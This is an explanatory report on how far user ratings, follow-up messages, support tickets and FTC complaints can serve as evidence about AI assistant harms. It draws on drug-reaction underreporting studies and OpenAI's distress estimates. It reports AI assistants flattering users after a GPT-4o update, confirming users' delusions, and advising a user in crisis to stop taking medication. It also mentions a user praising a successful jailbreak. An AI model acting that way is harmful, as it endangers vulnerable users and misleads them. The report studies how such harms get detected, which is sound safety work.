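# User Feedback and Complaints as Evidence about AI Safety

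## What is user feedback, and what could it show about safety?

User feedback is information about a product that comes from the people who use it. For an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, it includes anything from a click on a thumbs-down button to a complaint filed with a government agency. Developers gather most of it to improve the product, but some of it is also relevant to safety. A person who got dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, or who watched a relative follow it, may know about a fault that was not found in testing before release. The main difficulty in using a collection of such feedback as evidence is that how much it can establish depends on how the feedback came to be included.

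### The kinds of feedback and who collects them

An explicit rating is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beneath an answer. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 of them asked for feedback. The thumbs often lead to a short menu of reasons and a comment box, and the reasons offered are a fair guide to what the companies hope to learn. The menus always covered quality, such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only some included harm, bias or offensive content.

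Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give developers a score that is easy to collect. OpenAI looks at them in A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new version of a model while the others keep the old one. It has also used them in training, as a reward that makes the better-liked kind of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a GPT-4o update that flattered its users, describes both uses. OpenAI thinks a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That seems right, but the user may be reacting to a false statement or to a proper refusal.

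An implicit signal is behaviour that the developer reads as a judgement, such as returning daily, rephrasing a request or leaving. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested one on Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's own programmers. They had a language model rate the tone of each follow-up message, assuming that a message like "this doesn't work" was a judgement of the previous answer. Over nine weeks and 372 programmers, about 8% of messages had a positive or negative tone, while programmers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on only 0.6%. The automatic ratings agreed with human readers three times in four. Programmers whose messages were more negative were also less likely to return the following month, but the correlation was weak (0.15). Nam and colleagues intended the method for product research, to find conversations worth a closer look.

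A user report is a user's message that something went wrong. Reports differ mainly in where they go. An in-product report goes to the developer through a form or a menu. A support ticket goes to customer service, whose staff want to solve one person's problem and close the ticket. Complaints to regulators go to public agencies, which handle them differently. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two American examples from outside AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. The staff of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look across reports for a side effect that turns up unusually often with one vaccine.

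Public posts are not addressed to anyone in particular, and anyone can collect them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) presents a pipeline that automatically sorts social media posts about AI to look for new harms. This approach is fast because the only delay is the time people take to post. Its weakness is that posts spread when they are funny or shocking, and Dai, Raji and colleagues note that many serious faults are neither.

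The usefulness of feedback also depends on who collects it. A developer knows when each update went out and can change the system, but it can also ignore the feedback. An outside body, such as a regulator or a charity, has little information beyond the reports, but it can apply pressure through the law or the press. A client organisation, such as a hospital that buys an AI product and gathers its doctors' comments, falls between the two. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue for systems that tie reports to one AI product, combine them over time and act on the pattern, but they knew of no such system in mainstream use.

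### Safety arguments and structured evaluation

A safety argument is a claim that a system is safe enough for a given use, and the evidence for that claim. Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to use an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. The hospital might argue that the scribe is safe enough for routine visits because a doctor reads and corrects every note before signing it, and auditors who compared 500 randomly chosen notes with the recordings found no dose errors that doctors had missed.

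Engineers in safety-critical industries use the term "safety case", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines in the usual way as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. AI developers have not yet reached this standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as a goal to work towards and concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match.

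In a structured evaluation, evaluators choose the cases according to a plan and score them in a fixed way. The hospital's audit of 500 notes is one example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes another, in which specialists devise tests of whether a model can supply critical information at each of five stages of making a biological weapon. For its automated tests of this kind, OpenAI decides beforehand which score counts as a warning. Feedback differs because users pick the cases, and they send in whatever happened to strike them, each for their own reasons.

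Feedback can still serve as evidence in a safety argument. OpenAI lists several possible grounds for claiming that a model keeps to human values in unfamiliar situations, including that user reports and monitoring of earlier models showed no significant sign of failure. The strength of this inference depends on how likely a failure would have been to lead to a report.

### The steps from a harm to a report

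For a safety analyst to see a report of a harmful event, someone must first notice the harm, trace it to the product, and decide to tell somebody. The message must then reach the analyst.

Some events are lost at every step. Nam and colleagues point out that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. Users who don't notice a problem won't report it. People can also misjudge what caused a harm. A patient may mistake a drug reaction for a symptom of the illness, or the reverse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects reports of suspected drug reactions, cautions that it cannot be certain that the product caused the reaction in any given report.

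A user who notices a problem must then decide whether to report it, and busy people often have more pressing things to do. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied doctors' comments on an AI scribe in a large American hospital system. They observe that a doctor may correct an error in the note without reporting it.

In the last step, an organisation assesses the report. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company may learn of a possible safety incident from support tickets, reporting forms, regulators or the press, as well as from its own monitoring and staff. Staff then follow set procedures to decide whether the event qualifies as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. A ticket does not reach this assessment if customer service closes it as a billing dispute.

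Each step has a probability, given that the earlier steps happened. Multiplying them gives the reporting probability, r, the chance that one harmful event becomes a report that a safety analyst sees:

r = P(noticed) × P(attributed to the product, if noticed) × P(reported, if attributed) × P(reaches safety staff, if reported)

The number of reports to expect is then

expected reports = N × h × r + F

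where N is the number of conversations, h is the harm rate (the share of conversations that are harmful) and F is the number of false or mistaken reports. The following figures are invented, to show how the multiplication works.

| Step | Chance | Events remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A harm occurs, in 10 million conversations | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| The user notices it | 50% | 500 |
| The user attributes it to the product | 40% | 200 |
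| The user reports it | 5% | 10 |
| The report reaches safety staff | 50% | 5 |

If r = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200, a thousand harms yield five reports. Only one of the four probabilities, 0.05, looks alarming by itself. Fixing a single step helps less than one might hope. If every report reached safety staff, the analyst would still have only ten reports for the same thousand harms.

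Some reports are also false. Suppose that one harmless conversation in a million leads to a mistaken report that reaches the analyst. That adds about ten false reports to the five real ones, so two thirds of the fifteen are wrong. When real harm is rare, even a tiny rate of mistakes among harmless conversations can produce more false reports than real ones.

The formula simplifies by treating r as one number, when r differs from harm to harm. People are more likely to notice an insult than a wrong dose in a long clinical note, so reports will contain insults and wrong doses in quite different proportions from the conversations themselves. The formula also assumes that each event produces at most one report, but FDA staff find duplicates in which the consumer and the drug's maker have both reported the same case.

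It also counts conversations, which suits a harm that happens within a single one. Dai, Raji and colleagues discuss Reddit threads about severe mental health crises involving what looked like delusions fed by ChatGPT. Many of these crises had gone on for weeks. For harms like that, it is better to count users, and the person who reports the harm may well be the user's partner or friend.

### Finding a problem and measuring it

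Safety staff can use feedback to find problems that nobody had thought to look for. They can also try to estimate a problem's prevalence, the share of all conversations or users affected, but this requires far more from the data than finding the problem does.

One good report is enough to find a problem. In the invented example, r is only 0.005, but if there are 1,000 harms and each has the same independent chance of producing a true report that gets through, the chance of at least one such report is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99%. Heavy use can therefore make up for users' reluctance to report, unless some step has a probability of zero for a particular harm, in which case no amount of use will reveal it. With a credible transcript, an analyst can try to reproduce the fault, and if it recurs, it is real, however few people reported it.

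The scribe study shows both the strength and the limit of user feedback. It covered 50,123 consultations by 470 doctors, who left 467 written comments. Dai, Huang and colleagues set aside 77 of these as unrelated to safety and grouped the rest by topic. The largest group, 72 comments, concerned problems with medicines, such as misspelled names, wrong doses and poor instructions. These comments are a reason to recheck any assumption that the scribe handled prescriptions reliably.

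But we can't estimate how often the scribe gets a medicine wrong from 72 comments in 50,123 consultations. All 467 comments came from 55 doctors, one of whom submitted 151, while the other 415 doctors submitted none. Sleep medicine drew the second-most comments, apparently because one sleep specialist sent in so many, and Dai, Huang and colleagues decline to conclude that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. They treat the comments as signals that safety problems exist and make no claim about the absolute level of risk.

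The algebra makes the obstacle plain. Turning the formula round gives

h = (reports − F) / (N × r)

so anyone who wants the harm rate must know three other quantities. The developer knows N, though outsiders usually do not. Investigators can estimate F by checking reports one at a time. The trouble is r, because working it out means knowing about the harms that nobody reported. Take five true reports from the 10 million conversations. If r is 0.05, they stand for 100 harms; if r is 0.0005, they stand for 10,000. The reports look the same either way.

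For this reason, the FDA states in its *Drug Adverse Event Overview* that nobody can use its reports to estimate how often a reaction occurs. The FDA says that reporting depends partly on how long a drug has been on the market and how much publicity an event has had. The same limit applies to public posts. Posts on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum about using the assistant for therapy, companionship or emotional support seem to have increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Dai, Raji and colleagues think an observer could have spotted the trend almost as it happened, but could not have worked out from the posts how common such use was without usage data.

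Comparison is an intermediate case. An analyst who knows that r stayed the same, and how much N changed, can tell whether a harm doubled between spring and autumn without knowing r itself. VAERS staff do something similar when they compare reports of a side effect with the usual frequency. Doctors first noticed scattered cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports indicated that the raised risk was confined to younger men. Such comparisons are useful and take much less work than a full estimate of prevalence, but they become unreliable when r changes, as it can after a news story or a redesign of the reporting form.

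A random audit does not depend on r, provided that the auditors recognise the harm when they read it. They sample conversations at random and use the harmful share of the sample to estimate the harmful share of all conversations. But if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, auditors would have to read about 50,000 to expect five harmful ones, the number that users in the invented example reported without being asked.

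## Who rates an AI assistant's answers, and who stays silent?

Few of an AI assistant's answers get a rating. In the Cider Chat study, Nam and colleagues logged about 36,000 turns, each one a programmer's message and the assistant's reply. The programmers gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of them. These ratings came from roughly 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%. Few were rated even though the programmers were Google staff using a Google tool. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to people at work not wanting to stop and grade the help they are getting.

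### Rating rates in other assistants

Other assistants get ratings on a larger share of their answers, but none gets them on anywhere near half. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that finds papers and writes cited summaries. Users rated fewer than 2% of its reports. Clicks on links to papers predicted better than thumbs ratings whether a user would return, so the researchers used link clicks as their main measure of success. A link click shows that the reader wanted the paper, but the summary may still have been wrong.

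The highest rates come from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in 2022. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users at launch liked 3.4% to 4.0% of its messages, depending on the size of the model, and disliked about 3%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reported that, in the months that followed, users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%. Together these ratings covered about 5% of messages, but 19% of conversations contained a click, and 31% of users had clicked a thumb at least once. A rating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of messages, conversations or users.

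Asking users directly for a rating helps up to a point. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for conversational bots, the system asked people to score each chat from 1 to 5 at the end. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that users scored fewer than half of the conversations and quit the rest without rating them.

There is less public evidence about ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study of 1.5 million conversations but gives no figure for how often users rate answers. In a passage quoted by National Review, the study reports that users giving direct feedback rated answers to "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice, more highly than other answers.

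The few users who do rate answers mostly judge their quality. When BlenderBot users gave a reason for a thumbs-down, they usually chose "nonsensical" (1.04% of all messages) or "off topic" (0.85%). They called only 0.1% of messages inappropriate. That could mean BlenderBot was rarely offensive, or that offended users left without rating the message.

### What follow-up messages add

Users who never click the rating buttons still react to answers in what they type next. In Cider Chat, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% had a positive one, or roughly 2,500 complaints and 360 compliments, compared with 200 button clicks. The complaints also came from conversations in which users rarely clicked the buttons. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones, so programmers who were struggling tended to keep typing.

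Nam and colleagues suggest that the tone is lopsided because programmers have to point out a mistake to get a better answer, but gain nothing by saying thank you.

The method also has gaps. A third of conversations consisted of a single message, so there was no follow-up to read. The language model at first labelled pasted error logs as anger, so Nam and colleagues added a step that separated the human's words from machine-generated text. Human readers also disagreed with about a quarter of the "neutral" labels they checked. Since three quarters of all turns had that label, the method may have missed more judgements than it found.

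ChatGPT's follow-ups show the opposite balance from Cider Chat's. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI's automatic classifier labelled more than four times as many follow-ups satisfied as dissatisfied. The ratio was about seven to one for self-expression and less than three to one for technical help. The task therefore probably explains part of the contrast with Cider Chat, because users can see at once when code fails to run.

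But the ChatGPT ratio deserves little weight. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study's methods, points out that the people who checked the classifier barely agreed with one another about which interactions had gone well. Their agreement was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.72 for the two readers in the Cider Chat study.

Researchers' estimates of how much feedback the follow-ups contain also differ widely. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found it in only 3.89% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, and much of it was vague. The first figure covers only conversations with more than one exchange, which must explain some of the gap. The rest presumably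 depends on what the researchers counted as feedback.

Praise needs particular care as evidence about safety. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that requests that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. In one example, a user was pleased because a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safety training, had worked.

### Why approval can be too low or too high

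Whether a user rates an answer depends partly on how good the answer was. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random." Collecting more ratings does not correct the bias, because the new ratings are skewed in the same way as the old.

Let q be the share of answers that satisfy the user, u the chance that a satisfied user rates, and d the chance that a dissatisfied user rates. If satisfied users always click thumbs-up and dissatisfied users always click thumbs-down, then

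approval = (q × u) / (q × u + (1 − q) × d)

Each row below covers 10,000 answers from a hypothetical assistant, and 8,000 of those answers (80%) satisfy the user. The rating habits are invented.

| Who rates more often | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users | 0.5% | 5% | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% | 80 | 20 | 80% |
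| Satisfied users | 2% | 0.5% | 160 | 10 | 94% |

The assistant is equally good in every row. A worse one could even get a higher approval rate, since an assistant that satisfied only 60% of its users would have a rate of 86% with the rating habits in the bottom row.

Only the ratio of u to d matters here, not the overall rating rate. That ratio cannot be calculated from the ratings alone, so somebody has to judge a sample of the answers that users left unrated.

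Meta compared users' ratings of BlenderBot's messages with paid crowdworkers' ratings of messages that users had left unrated. Users approved of 54% of the messages they rated, while crowdworkers judged 82.5% of a sample of the unrated messages to be good. If both groups had the same standards, users were about four times as likely to rate a message they disliked as one they liked. Their standards did differ somewhat, since at launch the crowdworkers had disagreed with 30% of likes and 21% of dislikes. The average user rating was a misleading measure of overall quality, but individual ratings were still informative, because crowdworkers judged liked messages good more often than the rest and disliked messages much less often.

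Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, treat it as normal for unhappy users to be overrepresented among raters. They cite a deployment with a raw approval rate of 34% and an estimated true quality of 83%.

A high share of thumbs-up ratings does not by itself show that happy users are more likely to rate than unhappy ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three quarters of rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had a thumbs-up in late 2024. Anthropic would see that share if 75% of all conversations were satisfactory and everyone was equally likely to rate. It would also see it if 90% were satisfactory and unhappy users were three times as likely to rate, or if only 50% were satisfactory and happy users were three times as likely to rate.

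The choice of feedback channel can change the results just as much. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) compared app-store reviews of six assistants. Claude came last, with 47.7% of its reviews negative and an average of 3.19 stars, and Microsoft Copilot came first, with 3.99. An analyst who saw only the reviews would think Claude's users were unusually unhappy, while the thumbs ratings alone would suggest they were mostly pleased. The two measure different things, since a reviewer may be angry about a price or a usage limit but content with the answers.

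### Which users rate

The most direct evidence on who rates comes from a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, reported in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). The researchers recruited most participants because they had given feedback. Daily users were more likely than others to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both links were statistically significant but weak.

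Age and gender made little difference to the kind of feedback people gave, though their region was related to whether they wrote comments. Respondents were mostly young and mostly male, but ChatGPT's users were too at the time, so this does not show that young men rate answers more than others. Younger respondents were somewhat more confident that they could judge an AI system's performance.

People who wrote comments mainly wanted to help develop the technology, comment on their own use of it or report a bug. A social or ethical concern about an answer was the least common of the motives the survey listed. This fits the BlenderBot reasons and suggests that comment boxes may be a poor source of evidence about harm.

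Some users stay silent because they don't know they can give feedback. Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, 35% said they hadn't known they could.

Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample represents neither ChatGPT's users nor its raters, and one of their figures supports this. More than half of those who used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Server logs from other assistants show far less frequent rating. Either the survey reached unusually keen raters or people overestimate how often they click.

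The evidence on income and schooling is indirect. Cooper and Zafiroglu draw on older research into how technologies spread, which found that early adopters tend to be richer and better educated than later ones. That is a reason to expect the ChatGPT feedback of 2023 to have come disproportionately from such people, but it doesn't show which users with access choose to rate answers. The argument is also weaker for later feedback, because by the time of OpenAI's 2025 usage study, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, far too many to count as early adopters. App-store reviews don't provide the missing evidence, since they show a star rating and a text but not the writer's income.

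### Who is missing

People who quit are the hardest group to study using a product's own data. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that frustrated messages to ChatGPT, such as "thats still wrong", were among the strongest signs that a user would stop using it. Cider Chat showed the same tendency, but Nam and colleagues sampled only people who had made more than ten requests, about the median. This left out people who tried the assistant a few times and gave up. When unhappy users leave, later ratings come from the people who stayed, so approval can rise even if the answers have not improved.

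Children are missing even from the usage data that might show how unrepresentative the raters are. AI Humanist's *More personal less professional the changing ways we use ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI's usage study included no data on under-18s, although adults aged 18 to 26 sent nearly half of the messages. Given how much young adults use ChatGPT, under-18s very likely use it too.

The evidence about people who don't read the interface's language is weak. Most of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents reported no barrier to using ChatGPT or giving feedback, and those who did report one most often named language or a poor internet connection. But Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited many respondents from a survey panel that admitted only people who said they were fluent in English, so the language barrier is almost certainly larger than the survey results indicate.

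Many people also use a model through another company's product. A customer chatting with a shop's assistant may not know which company made the model, and would normally send any complaint to the shop. The large studies leave these people out. The Claude ratings come only from Anthropic's Claude.ai, and OpenAI's usage study covered only consumer plans.

Some people affected by an AI assistant's answers have never used it. ChatGPT accepts ratings only from people who have sent it a message. A patient can't rate the incorrect note an AI scribe wrote for their doctor, and a person slandered by a chatbot in someone else's conversation can't rate that answer. Analysts can give extra weight to groups that rarely rate answers, but weighting can't recover the views of groups with no way to rate them.

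## How much harm is never reported?

Medicine has the best evidence on this question. Researchers there can look for harm directly, in patients' records or by questioning doctors, and then see how much of it anyone reported.

### Unreported drug reactions

Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, investigators monitored patients closely, counted the drug reactions they found, and calculated what share had never reached the official reporting system. For example, they might write to the doctor of every patient given a new drug to ask what had happened to the patient since and which events the doctor had reported. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

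If 94% of reactions go unreported, the reporting probability (r) is 0.06 and each report represents about 17 reactions. At 82% unreported, each report represents about 6 reactions, and at 98%, 50. An analyst who used the 94% median to estimate total reactions from a count of reports could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The investigators may also have missed some reactions, in which case the true unreported share was higher.

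Doctors in general practice reported serious drug reactions more often than reactions overall. Five studies there found that a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, however, the figure for serious reactions was 95%. Across nineteen studies that each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

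Whether a reaction gets reported may depend as much on local practice as on its severity. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. Doctors reported 4% of 674 episodes to the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff reported about 72% of severe skin reactions.

Recent figures are no better. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital. For *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026) used diagnosis codes to search about 23,500 admissions to four Swiss hospitals. They read 814 patient files, stopping once they had confirmed 200 admissions caused by a drug, and estimate that there are roughly 500 such admissions a year.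 Between 2018 and 2022, the same hospitals sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year, about 4% of that estimate, and some of those reports were for reactions that had not led to an admission.

Their broad definition included drug poisonings, which made up more than a quarter of the 200 cases. A doctor may not think of an overdose as a side effect to report, but leaving out the poisonings only raises the figure from 4% to 5%.

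Patients can report reactions too, though those who do usually tell only a health professional. Dedefo, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Consumers’ knowledge and experiences of adverse drug reaction reporting in Australia*, surveyed 544 people who had recently taken a medicine. Of the 405 who had ever had a side effect, 145 had reported one to somebody, and only 22 (5% of the 405) had told the national regulator.

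Even 5% is probably too high. It counts anyone who had ever made a report, even if they had left other side effects unreported. Nearly two thirds of the respondents also had a university degree, and *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found that better-educated people were more likely to report.

### Complaints about ChatGPT to the Federal Trade Commission

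The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, accepts complaints about AI products. Gizmodo requested the complaints about ChatGPT from roughly the year to mid-2025 and reported in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* that there were 93. Some were about ordinary consumer problems, such as a subscription that was hard to cancel or a fake ChatGPT site. In others, people blamed ChatGPT's instructions for making a puppy sick and for skin burns they got while cleaning a washing machine.

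Most of the complaints Gizmodo printed alleged psychological harm. A Virginia user in their sixties described weeks of stories about murder and surveillance, some of which ChatGPT had confirmed as real. The user had gone more than 24 hours without sleep. A mother in Utah complained that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. Gizmodo chose them because they stood out, so they don't show what share of the 93 complaints concerned mental health.

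Gizmodo could not verify any of the complaints because the FTC had removed identifying details. Some are hard to interpret. A user in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint." An official looking for consumer fraud might dismiss that as baseless, but it could have come from someone whom a chatbot had drawn into a delusion.

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a larger file of about 200 complaints, but it covers several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The two files may overlap, so adding them could count some complaints twice. Many of the complaints in FedScoop's file were commercial, such as those about usage limits or a lack of customer support, and some people had confused xAI with cryptocurrency services. The FTC uses the database to direct its investigations and spot trends in fraud, so it is better suited to billing complaints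 than to reports of mental health crises.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress among users

A few months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of users show certain signs of distress in a given week, without relying on complaints. The table also converts the shares into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users, as Platformer did.

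| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

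To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation and asked outside mental health experts to review the guides. It then used a system that flags such conversations to estimate how often they occurred in real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI calls the result an initial analysis and warns that the numbers may change materially as its definitions, methods and user population change.

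The main technical difficulty is that the conversations are so rare. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and the false alarms can outnumber the real cases, just as mistaken user reports can. Suppose that 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis, and that a detector catches six of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag about 16 people, ten of them wrongly, so counting the flags would give more than twice the true prevalence. A detector that missed half the real cases and raised no false alarms would give half the true prevalence. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the rate of false alarms or of missed cases, so an outsider can't tell whether 0.07% is too high or too low.

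Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. Raicu quotes this warning in *About Chatbot Psychosis* and notes that the subtitle of OpenAI's announcement advertises a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses. The warning applies more to this claimed improvement than to the prevalence figures, which did little to help OpenAI's image.

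### Why the complaints cannot be divided by the estimates

Dividing 93 complaints by 560,000 users does not give a reporting rate, because signs of distress are not the same as harm caused by the product. Many people who mention suicide to ChatGPT would have been suicidal without it, and it may have helped some of them. One person in FedScoop's file complained about losing GPT-4o, saying that their psychiatrist had seen them improve with its help.

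Estimating harm from figures on distress requires knowing how often ChatGPT's answers made matters worse. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards and updated model cut unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't give the starting level. The updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about these topics, but OpenAI had picked difficult cases that were likely to provoke failures, so the result doesn't show how often answers fail in ordinary use.

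The two counts also measure different things. The complaints came from Americans over about a year and covered every kind of grievance, while the estimates describe one week's users worldwide, many of whom would be counted again the next week. Unhappy users could have written to OpenAI, posted on Reddit or hired a lawyer instead of complaining to the FTC.

The comparison does show how little anyone could have learned about scale from the FTC file. If a tenth of the 560,000 people lived in the United States, and ChatGPT made things worse for one in a hundred of those, that would be 560 people in a single week, six times the number of complaints on all subjects in a year. Both fractions are guesses, and the true number could be far lower or higher, but the 93 complaints would not have helped an analyst tell which.

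The complaints were more useful as a warning. The Utah mother complained in March 2025, seven months before OpenAI published its estimates. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations while ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not know how common disturbing conversations were.

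OpenAI has since reported on its alignment blog that AI judges reviewing millions of conversations found some problems that users had described and others that users had only hinted at or apparently could not notice. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) notes that OpenAI also released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. But finding a troubling conversation is not enough if nobody can respond in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material.

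### Why people do not report

The best-documented reason people don't report harm is that they don't know about the reporting system. It came up in 10 of the 13 studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed, and the share of patients giving it ranged from 11% to 73%. In *Barriers and enablers of adverse drug event reporting in South Africa*, 45 of 58 medicine users who had not reported a reaction said they hadn't known where to report it. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* (Aslam, Abdul Majid and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey at an Indian hospital in which 78% of patients said they would tell their doctor about a reaction, but 83% didn't know they could report it themselves. ChatGPT's users can face the same problem. The Utah mother told the FTC that she couldn't find a contact number for OpenAI.

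Many people know about a harm but think it too minor to report. In the Australian survey, 39% of those who had not reported a side effect gave this reason, making it the most common. Of the 41 people who wrote in their own reason, 21 had assumed that their doctor or another professional would report the side effect. A person using a chatbot at home usually has no such professional to rely on.

It is harder to measure how often people don't report harm because they doubt a report will help. Costa and colleagues list a lack of feedback or action by the authorities among patients' reasons for not reporting, but they group it with several others and give no separate figure. Aslam and colleagues also count lack of feedback among the main barriers to reporting. The doubt can be reasonable. The FTC doesn't respond to each complaint, and one Claude subscriber in FedScoop's file said that Anthropic's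 support staff had never answered repeated messages.

The drug studies offer less evidence about shame as a reason for not reporting harm. Costa and colleagues considered fear and guilt as possible reasons, but found that neither was a main one. This finding may not apply to chatbots, since most people would find it easier to admit to a rash than to having believed they were the target of an assassination plot. Surveys are also a poor way to study shame, because someone too embarrassed to report a harm may be too embarrassed to tell an interviewer about it.

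People do conceal the kind of distress that OpenAI tried to measure. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Nobody close to her could have reported a problem with those conversations while she was alive, because nobody knew about them.

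Other harms go unreported because the user is delusional and doesn't believe that anything has gone wrong with the chatbot. A Florida user complained to the FTC only after realising that a spiritual experience with ChatGPT had been, in their word, "synthetic[ally]" produced. Users who never realise this have no reason to complain, so a report depends on a relative like the Utah mother, who knew what ChatGPT was telling her son.

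After a user dies, any report has to come from someone else, such as a grieving relative who finds the conversation, connects it with the death and decides to tell somebody. In general practice, doctors were more likely to report a drug reaction if it was serious. The pattern may be reversed for psychosis and suicide, because the users who are harmed most are the least able to report it.

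## Which harms can users not see?

Some harms are almost impossible for users to notice because the answer looked right and the conversation felt useful. Unlike people who keep quiet out of shame or because they can't find the form, these users don't know that anything went wrong, so the chance that they report it is close to zero, however easy the developer makes reporting.

Users may be unable to see five kinds of harm: errors they lack the knowledge to check; unequal treatment that shows only when someone compares many cases; harm to someone else; slow changes in their own beliefs, skills or dependence; and harm to the judgement they would need to notice it. One event can involve several of these kinds.

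### Errors the user can't check

Code can do everything its author wanted and still let an attacker in, so security is a good test of whether users can spot an assistant's mistakes. In the best-known early study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 students and professionals wrote code with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

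Two experiments from 2026 found no such drop in security. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built a small web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The researchers scored each working program from 0 to 5, with a point for each common weakness it avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, and the differences were not statistically significant. All three groups did badly, and more than nine in ten programs in each group had the same flaw, which lets a malicious website send commands in a logged-in user's name.

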